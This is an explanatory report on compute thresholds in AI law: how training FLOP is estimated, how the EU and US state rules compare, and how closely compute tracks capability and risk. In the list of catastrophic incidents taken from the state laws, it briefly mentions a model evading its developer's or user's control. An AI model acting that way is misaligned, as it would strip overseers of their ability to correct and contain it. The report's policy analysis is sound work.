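# What makes a good compute threshold for AI regulation: risk-tracking, resilience to circumvention, clarity and flexibility

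## What is a compute threshold, and what is it for?

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies requirements to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer once the computation used to train the model passes a stated amount. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers above the threshold typically have to notify a regulator or publish a safety plan, assess the model for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents, while those below it face few or none of these requirements.

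Lawmakers care about the harm a model might do, but they can't measure that before the model exists, so they use computation, which they can measure, as a proxy. How well the proxy works depends on whether the models above the threshold are the dangerous ones, whether developers can stay below it without giving anything up, whether developers can tell which side of it they are on, and whether anyone can adjust it when the technology changes.

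### Training compute

Most of the models these laws target are large language models. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random, so the output is meaningless at first. During training, software feeds the model text split into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes.

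The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips mostly use. A FLOP count measures an amount of computation, while chip makers advertise a speed, FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's rating the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold would take about 53,000 of those chips running at full speed for a week, or about 1,000 of them for a year. Real training runs never keep the chips fully busy, so they would need more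 chips or more time.

Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can leave the chips out of it and use a standard estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens. The formula leaves out some smaller computations and assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only that fraction.

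Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than two-fifths of the one in the American state laws, so the model falls under the EU rule but not the state laws.

Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. They call their assumed rental price for chips rather optimistic, and the figures exclude staff and all experiments before the final run. They report that the compute used for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about twenty months.

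Pre-training is the large training run on a broad body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards the better attempts. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Yet post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute toward a threshold, while the EU and the three states also count later stages.

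Inference is the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can use more computation on answers in total than its developer used for training. The thresholds don't count this computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU Act, the former US federal order and the UK's emerging code, and found that none of them addresses inference.

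### Why the law uses a proxy

The state laws are specific about the harm they have in mind. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share a definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

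- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

In principle, a law could state how much of that risk is acceptable, as rules in other industries do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can support such a number with long records of component failures, but there are no comparable records of chatbots helping people build weapons. Koessler and colleagues judge AI risk estimates too unreliable to settle decisions on their own.

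They would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack. Capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute is, but they can be tested only once the model exists. By then, the developer has spent the money and has the weights on its servers, where a thief could copy them.

Developers can estimate how much compute a model will need before they train it. A large run ties up thousands of chips, and no company starts one without working out how long it will take and what it will cost. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer with such an estimate can put strong security in place before training begins. Early estimates also allow statutes to apply before a model is finished. New York's definition covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" the stated amount of computing power, and the Illinois definition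 covers anyone who initiates the training of a model that meets the specification.

Training compute can be measured early, but it indicates risk only indirectly. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more potential for harm. Each of these relationships is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Training compute also tracks cost, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small start-ups.

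### A first filter

Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a threshold should trigger only modest duties. The threshold is meant to separate the few models that deserve a closer look from the many that almost certainly don't. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, these duties cost the developer some paperwork and testing, while a ban on release would cost far more. As an exception, they would let the threshold trigger a few precautions before the results are in, provided the developer may drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

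Regulators in other fields already screen this way. In Heim and Koessler's examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. A platform with that many users is large enough to be worth checking, but its size doesn't make it harmful.

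New York's law uses training compute to determine which developers must write a framework, and capability assessments to determine which safeguards they apply. A large developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on those assessments. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The European Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

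Heim and Koessler hold that, other things equal, stricter duties should come with a higher threshold. The EU's approach does not fit this reasoning well when compared with the American federal order, which mostly required reports, at a threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU sets its threshold at a tenth of that, yet it requires developers to evaluate their models, mitigate systemic risks and maintain cybersecurity.

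A compute threshold is also only one part of AI law. A biased hiring tool does harm whatever its size, and rules about hiring tools are the right way to address it. Small models raise copyright and privacy problems too, which is why the EU has separate duties for every general-purpose model. Heim and Koessler expect most AI requirements not to depend on compute at all. Ansari is much more critical of compute as a proxy for capability, and argues that "training compute determines capability" is now false for the most advanced systems, but would still keep the threshold as a pre-screen.

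### The rules as they stand in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first working example of a compute threshold. Besides its general threshold, it set a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which also used a compute threshold. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

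Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the law's threshold as 10^26 operations. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the law's duties, which are mainly publishing and reporting.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite aligned the definition of covered models with California's. The original definition also required more than $100 million in compute costs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315.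 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out the law's requirement for annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires.

The EU's threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act, though the Commission has the power to change it. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Enforcement has nonetheless begun. The EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

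| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What counts | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026; no revenue test |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Compute used in training, with no list of stages | Notify the government of training; report on security of the weights; share results of adversarial testing | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
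| California SB 1047 | 10^26, with compute costs above $100 million | Training compute; fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 made a new covered model | Written safety protocol; shutdown capability; outside audits; incident reports | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Safety framework; report before release; risk assessments sent to the state; incident reports | In force since January 2026; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
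| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | Safety framework; report by release; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027; heavier duties above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties a year later; heavier duties above $500 million |

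The revenue test in the last column matters because it limits enforcement in two of the three state laws. A smaller company that crosses 10^26 must still publish a basic transparency report and disclose critical safety incidents, but in New York and Illinois the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is harder to avoid the laws by being based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

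No known model had passed the 10^26 threshold when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared. Crowell & Moring now count a handful, and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators did not expect the threshold to catch every dangerous model indefinitely. In the act's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledge that models developed by smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

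## What are the four criteria, and what error does each guard against?

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers. It can err by covering a model that doesn't pose the risk the law addresses (over-inclusion) or by missing one that does (under-inclusion).

Every rule of this kind misclassifies some cases. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on why technology laws go wrong, uses legal theorist Frederick Schauer's example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, so a law requiring everyone to drive safely would fit its purpose better, but it would be very hard to enforce because drivers and police would argue over every case. A compute threshold shouldn't have to sort perfectly either. Its quality depends on how many errors it makes, where they come from and whether anyone can fix them.

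In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) name four criteria for a compute threshold: risk-tracking, resilience to circumvention, clarity and flexibility. Each addresses a different source of mistakes. Risk-tracking concerns mistakes that arise when nobody reacts to the threshold, and resilience concerns those that developers add by reacting. Clarity concerns disagreement among people who apply the rule in good faith. Flexibility concerns the mistakes that build up as technology changes and how hard they are to correct.

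### Twenty models

Suppose developers release 20 large models in a year, and 6 of them pose the risk lawmakers had in mind. Eight of the 20 are above the compute threshold, including 5 of the risky ones. The threshold makes 4 mistakes, because it covers 3 models that are not risky and misses 1 risky model.

Risk-tracking is how closely the models above the threshold match the models that pose the regulated risk. Here, the threshold covers 5 of the 6 risky models, and 5 of the 8 models it covers are risky. These two figures measure risk-tracking, provided that developers are training just as they would have without the law. They are more informative than the threshold's overall accuracy of 16 out of 20, because most models are harmless and a law that covered nothing would still get 14 right.

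The tally depends on which risk the law is meant to address. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* illustrates this with legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's hypothetical rule against vehicles in a park. If the rule is meant to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it keeps out electric cars for no reason, and if it is meant to prevent loud music, it does nothing about portable speakers. Similarly, the 6 models most likely to help someone build a weapon may not be the 6 most likely to spread disinformation, so a threshold that tracks weapons risk well can track disinformation risk badly.

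In practice, a regulator can't complete the tally. It can count the 8 models above the threshold, and testing may show that 3 of them are harmless. The risky model below the threshold is much harder to find because the threshold doesn't require anyone to test it. Companies usually complain about over-inclusion, but under-inclusion may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

Now suppose two developers of risky models change how they train, or how they count compute, so that their models fall just below the threshold but remain as capable as before. The threshold now covers 6 models, 3 of them risky, and misses 3 risky models instead of 1. Resilience to circumvention is how well the threshold continues to cover risky models when developers try to avoid it in ways like these. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a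 measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

States also circumvent rules. A 1967 treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit. These missiles were never "in orbit" in the treaty's sense, yet they could strike from space and evade American early warning. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban that covered them until 1979.

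A developer that gets below the threshold by training a weaker model that is no longer risky hasn't circumvented it, and the model is correctly excluded. Heim and Koessler also don't count general improvements in training methods as circumvention, because they regard them as natural progress. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), point out that thresholds themselves push developers toward techniques that use less compute. An outsider often won't know whether a developer chose an efficient method to save money or to avoid the law. The remedies still differ, because a regulator can close an accounting loophole by rewriting the rule for counting compute, while general progress requires a new threshold number.

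An unclear threshold can leave it uncertain which models the law covers, even when everyone is honest. Suppose that, in the original set of 20 models, 2 of the 12 below the line are there only if the developer leaves out the compute it used to generate training data. One is the risky model that the threshold missed, and the other is harmless. If that compute doesn't count, the law covers 8 models, 3 of them harmless, and misses 1 risky one. If it does count, the law covers 10 models, including all 6 risky ones and 4 harmless ones.

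Both readings produce 4 mistakes, so risk-tracking gives little reason to prefer either. But the two developers can't know whether they have legal duties, and two officials could enforce the same sentence against different companies. Clarity is how reliably a developer acting in good faith can tell, in time, whether it is covered. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, when developers can't tell, some do more than the law requires out of caution, others do too little by accident and face penalties, and the public pays for the litigation. Even a number as exact as 10^26 doesn't prevent these problems if people disagree about what to count.

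The same example shows why a threshold needs flexibility. Two years later, developers have released another 20 models, and nobody has changed the law. Compute has become cheaper, so 14 of the new models are above the threshold. Regulators have also learned that most models like the earlier ones are manageable, so a model now has to be more capable to count as risky. Six of the new models are risky by this standard, but developers used more efficient methods to train 2 of them with compute below the threshold. The threshold therefore covers 10 harmless models and misses 2 risky ones, which makes 12 mistakes. A law that covered no models would make 6 mistakes, one for each risky model.

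Arnold and Bernardo consider this kind of simultaneous drift in both directions unfortunate but entirely plausible. Flexibility is how easily someone can correct it by changing the number or the definition. Suppose a regulator raises the threshold until only 7 models are above it, including the same 4 risky ones. The number of mistakes falls from 12 to 5, but the threshold still misses the 2 risky models below it, and raising it further can't capture them.

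| Situation | Models covered | Risky models covered | Harmless models covered (over-inclusion) | Risky models missed (under-inclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts to the rule | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Two developers avoid it | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody avoids it, but the broader counting rule applies | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Two years later, same threshold | 14 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Two years later, higher threshold | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

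US export controls on supercomputers ran into problems like those in the last two rows. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform per second. The government raised that threshold six times between 1994 and 2000, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked, but the government kept the metric until 2006.

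### Where the list comes from

Arnold and Bernardo proposed the four criteria in response to a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote a few months before the state passed SB 53. The draft highlighted three considerations for choosing a threshold: when a quantity first becomes measurable, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The final version kept those three and did not adopt the four additions by name, though it stressed flexibility elsewhere and recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric itself as well as update the threshold's value. No legislature or official body has endorsed the four published criteria as a set.

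Most of these ideas had appeared in earlier work. Heim and Koessler list six useful features of training compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists six advantages that match them almost one for one. Erben and colleagues list four, with "capability-tracking" in place of "risk-tracking". Capability-tracking is a more modest claim because it leaves open how much harm a capable model will do. They also set three aims for rules on counting compute: a clear way to decide which training techniques count, a limit on how much developers have to track, and principles that regulators can keep using as technology changes.

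*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six requirements that any legal definition should meet under European and American law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because under the principle of proportionality EU action must not exceed what its objectives require. It must not be under-inclusive, because regulation must be effective. Precision and understandability rest on the European principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, under which people must not have to guess at what a statute means. Practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice. A court may therefore strike down a hopelessly unclear definition, while an inflexible one can remain in force long after it has stopped being useful.

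| Criterion | Heim and Koessler | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* | Erben and colleagues | Schuett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-tracking | Indicates capabilities and risks | Correlates with capabilities and thus risk | Tracks capabilities | Neither over- nor under-inclusive |
| Resilience to circumvention | Difficult to circumvent | Essential for training, so hard to reduce without losing performance | Resists circumvention (named outside the main list) | No separate requirement |
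| Clarity | Easy to measure | Objective and quantifiable | Clear rules on what counts; limited tracking | Precise, understandable, practicable |
| Flexibility | Not among the features | Not among the advantages | Principles that last as technology changes | Accommodates technical progress |
| Outside the four | Measurable early; externally verifiable; tracks cost | Can be estimated before training; externally verifiable; indicates resources | Measurable before deployment; externally verifiable; tracks cost | None |

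Flexibility is absent from the first two columns because those lists set out the strengths of training compute, and flexibility isn't one of them. Both works discuss updating at length, but as a problem. A list of strengths makes a poor set of criteria because it leaves out weaknesses. Arnold and Bernardo's list is better in this respect because, although they support compute thresholds, they include a criterion on which they think compute does worse than capability-based or risk-based thresholds.

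Schuett has no requirement about circumvention, presumably because a definition that people can dodge is under-inclusive anyway. In the 20-model example, avoidance did show up as under-inclusion. The two are still worth separating, because a rule that sorts models well when it passes may stop doing so once companies look for ways around it.

The sources also disagree about what flexibility means. For Schuett, a flexible definition contains only elements that are unlikely to change, so nobody needs to update it. Heim and Koessler want regulators to be able to revise the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo accept either approach, as well as a threshold that adjusts automatically. This matters for compute because a fixed number of operations fails Schuett's standard but can meet the others if someone has the power and staff to change it.

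Schuett then applied the requirements to existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" and found them over-inclusive, vague and in some cases under-inclusive, but flexible enough. Some had lasted for decades. A compute threshold is far more precise than any definition of intelligence, but it becomes outdated much faster.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Heim is an author of three of the lists, and Arnold and Bernardo refer readers to Heim and Koessler and to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Schuett's list is the best independent check, since it predates every compute threshold in law. It contains three of the four criteria in some form.

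### Early measurement, verification and cost

Three properties appear on nearly every list of compute's strengths but not among the four criteria. Is it defensible to leave them out?

Early measurement is part of clarity if clarity includes being able to tell in time whether a threshold applies. The California report gives two reasons why timing matters. Developers who know early that a law will cover them can prepare, and some duties make no sense if they arrive late. A developer can't follow rules about handling training data if it learns only after release that they applied. A threshold based on the number of users could be clear once a model has users, but it would be useless for duties that must be met before then.

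Verification by outsiders falls mostly under resilience, since the easiest way to avoid a threshold is to report a false number or none. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites experience with an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that companies may not comply when they alone decide whether a law covers them. Compute has an advantage here because, as Heim and Koessler note, the companies that rent out chips can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

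Verification also helps with clarity, because records that an outsider can inspect will settle some honest disputes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that every element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable, so that authorities can check compliance objectively. Verification is the hardest of the three omissions to defend, because people drafting a law can easily forget a property that matters to two criteria but is named in neither. But it doesn't guard against a new kind of sorting mistake, so it can stay off the list if everyone understands that resilience includes resistance to lying.

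Leaving cost-tracking off the list seems right, because it affects who bears the burden of a threshold's mistakes, not whether the threshold sorts models correctly. Covering a harmless model wastes some staff time at a large company but might end the project at a university lab. Legislators can deal with that separately, as the state laws do with their revenue tests. They may have to, because a fixed amount of compute becomes a worse guide to a developer's wealth every year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. At that rate, their $70 million training run would cost around $35 million two years later, and more small developers could afford to cross the threshold.

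### More than a number

The four criteria apply to the whole definition of a threshold, which includes the number, the metric, the rule for counting it and the procedure for updating it. Public arguments tend to focus on the number, such as whether 10^25 is too low.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, shows how much the parts of a threshold besides the number matter. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 and the final version both used 10^26 operations. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, the May version also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The final version dropped that clause and instead required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. The May clause guarded against under-inclusion, because it would have brought in capable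 models that used less compute if training methods improved. The cost requirement guarded against over-inclusion, because it would have let out models that used a lot of compute if compute became cheaper.

The counting rule can matter as much. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises proposed guidelines under which developers would leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. It argues that developers could exploit these exclusions to omit substantial portions of their work. Any such exclusion also raises the threshold in practice, even though the number in the statute stays the same.

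Some definitions let people correct a threshold's mistakes in individual cases. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can try to show that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In the 20-model example, these two routes could release the 3 harmless models and add the 1 that the threshold missed. They make the EU's lower threshold less drastic than it appears, though someone has to examine the model for each correction, and the result comes later than a compute estimate would. The interim definition in Biden's executive order had neither route, so the threshold alone determined which models developers had to report.

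The laws also differ in how their thresholds can be updated. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the EU Act lets the Commission amend its threshold by delegated act, which doesn't require reopening the law, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. If a reassessment finds that California's threshold is wrong, the legislature still has to change it.

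## How closely does training compute follow risk?

The example of 20 models assumed that someone knew which 6 were risky. Nobody knows this for real models, so the case for training compute depends on how compute relates to prediction error, how prediction error relates to capability, and how capability relates to harm. There is plenty of evidence about the first relationship but little about the last.

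Compute can be a weak predictor of harm even if it correlates fairly well with capability and capability correlates fairly well with harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first correlation is 0.8 and the second is 0.6. If compute affects harm only through capability, its correlation with harm is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Squaring that gives 0.23, so compute would account for less than a quarter of the variation in harm between models.

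### From compute to prediction error

Prediction error is usually called loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model assigned that token a probability of 100%, 0.69 if 50%, and 1.39 if 25%. Developers average the loss over text the model has not seen, and also call this average log-perplexity.

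Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to compute. A simple one is:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, k and b by training models of many sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Suppose b is 0.15, a realistic value, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss 0.40 above E. With 10^25 FLOP the gap shrinks to 0.28, and with 10^26 to 0.20. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining gap, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

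The link between training compute and model performance is the best-supported step between compute and risk. Developers bet their own money on it when they use a scaling curve fitted to small, cheap models to plan a far more expensive training run.

But k and b hold for only one way of training. Heim and Koessler write that compute is directly related to capability for a given architecture and training algorithm. When a developer finds better data or a better method, the curve shifts and the same loss takes less compute. If an improvement cuts the compute needed to a third, a result that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10^25, but the threshold in the statute doesn't change. The curve also describes only pre-training. Heim and Koessler oppose counting later stages toward a threshold partly because the scaling laws available in 2024 gave no empirical basis for a cumulative total.

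### From prediction error to capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and he published the losses of OpenAI's own models in support. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

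That pattern is real, but researchers could tell which abilities would appear at which loss only after seeing the results. Loss is an average over all text, and most tokens are routine. Whether a model can find a software flaw may affect its prediction of only a tiny share of them.

The same problem appears when researchers compare compute with test scores. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues plot 231 language models and find that compute predicts aggregate performance better than performance on single tasks. This is expected, because a model may do unusually well or badly on one test depending on how well its training data happened to suit it, and these differences tend to cancel out in an average. Scoring also adds noise. On a multiple-choice question, the score depends on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answers listed,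 so a model can improve steadily while its score stays flat and then jumps.

The state laws focus on particular abilities that could cause harm, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. A high aggregate score makes those abilities more likely, but training compute predicts individual abilities less well than it predicts the aggregate score.

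Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, which show OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

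| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller spread, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

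If that is right, a compute threshold is much less reliable for deciding which models to leave alone than for deciding which to examine. A large, well-trained model will be at least fairly capable, so high training compute is a decent reason to examine it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o. Whether this weakens a compute threshold depends on how much compute the reinforcement learning used. If it used as much as pre-training, the increase would show up in the training compute total under a law that counts reinforcement learning.

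In at least one well-documented case, training a model to reason took little compute beyond pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. Adding the same share to a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the total to about 9.3 × 10^25. The developer may then have turned an ordinary chatbot into a strong reasoner while staying below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

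Khatri and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning has a scaling law of its own. They spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time training models on mathematics problems and measured the share of unseen problems that the models solved. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share solved after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, three times M gives 75% of the possible gain and nine times M gives 90%, so the first M units of compute add far more than the same amount added later.

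Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run and extrapolated it to 100,000 hours. The model's actual performance stayed close to the prediction, so Heim and Koessler's objection that later stages lack an empirical basis is weaker than it was in 2024.

The performance ceiling in reinforcement learning depends on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues raised the numerical precision of the model's final layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of extra compute would have got the old recipe past 0.52. The ceiling also rose with the size of the model, so pre-training still matters a good deal, but a law that adds pre-training and reinforcement learning compute together is adding operations with quite different effects. Two models trained with 10^26 FLOP each will differ if one had almost no reinforcement learning and the other had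 a great deal.

Reinforcement learning may not keep using so little compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3. A tenfold increase would take a developer from 3.75% of pre-training compute to 37.5%, and after a second, reinforcement learning would use more compute than pre-training. A cumulative count would then capture much of what it now misses, but a pre-training count, which Heim and Koessler prefer, would not.

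The wider trend fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and labs turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to use less than GPT-5.

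Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, recognized early that laws on frontier AI assumed greater capability would come from larger pre-training runs. That observation has held up well. The paper's suggestion that this approach might be reaching its limits has not held up, since OpenAI's pre-training losses began to fall quickly again in 2026.

Because of the weakening correlation, Erben and colleagues would use a FLOP figure only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, rather than to represent a fixed level of capability. Models from the same period share many of the same methods, so regulators have a fair chance of ranking them by compute. A fixed number in a statute applies the same threshold to models from different years, even though a 2026 model benefits from three more years of improved methods than a 2023 model.

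### From capability to harm

The link between capability and harm rests mostly on argument, because there is no series of AI catastrophes to compare with capability scores. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more harm from more capable models. Many abilities are dual-use, so a model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. People also use better models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure would do more harm.

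Both are sensible reasons to expect risk to rise with compute, but they don't establish how much it rises. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that harm also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks and accidents. Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute to train equally large models on similar text. One removes dangerous virology papers, tests the model for months and keeps the weights private, while the other publishes the weights the day training ends. The two models clearly pose different levels of risk.

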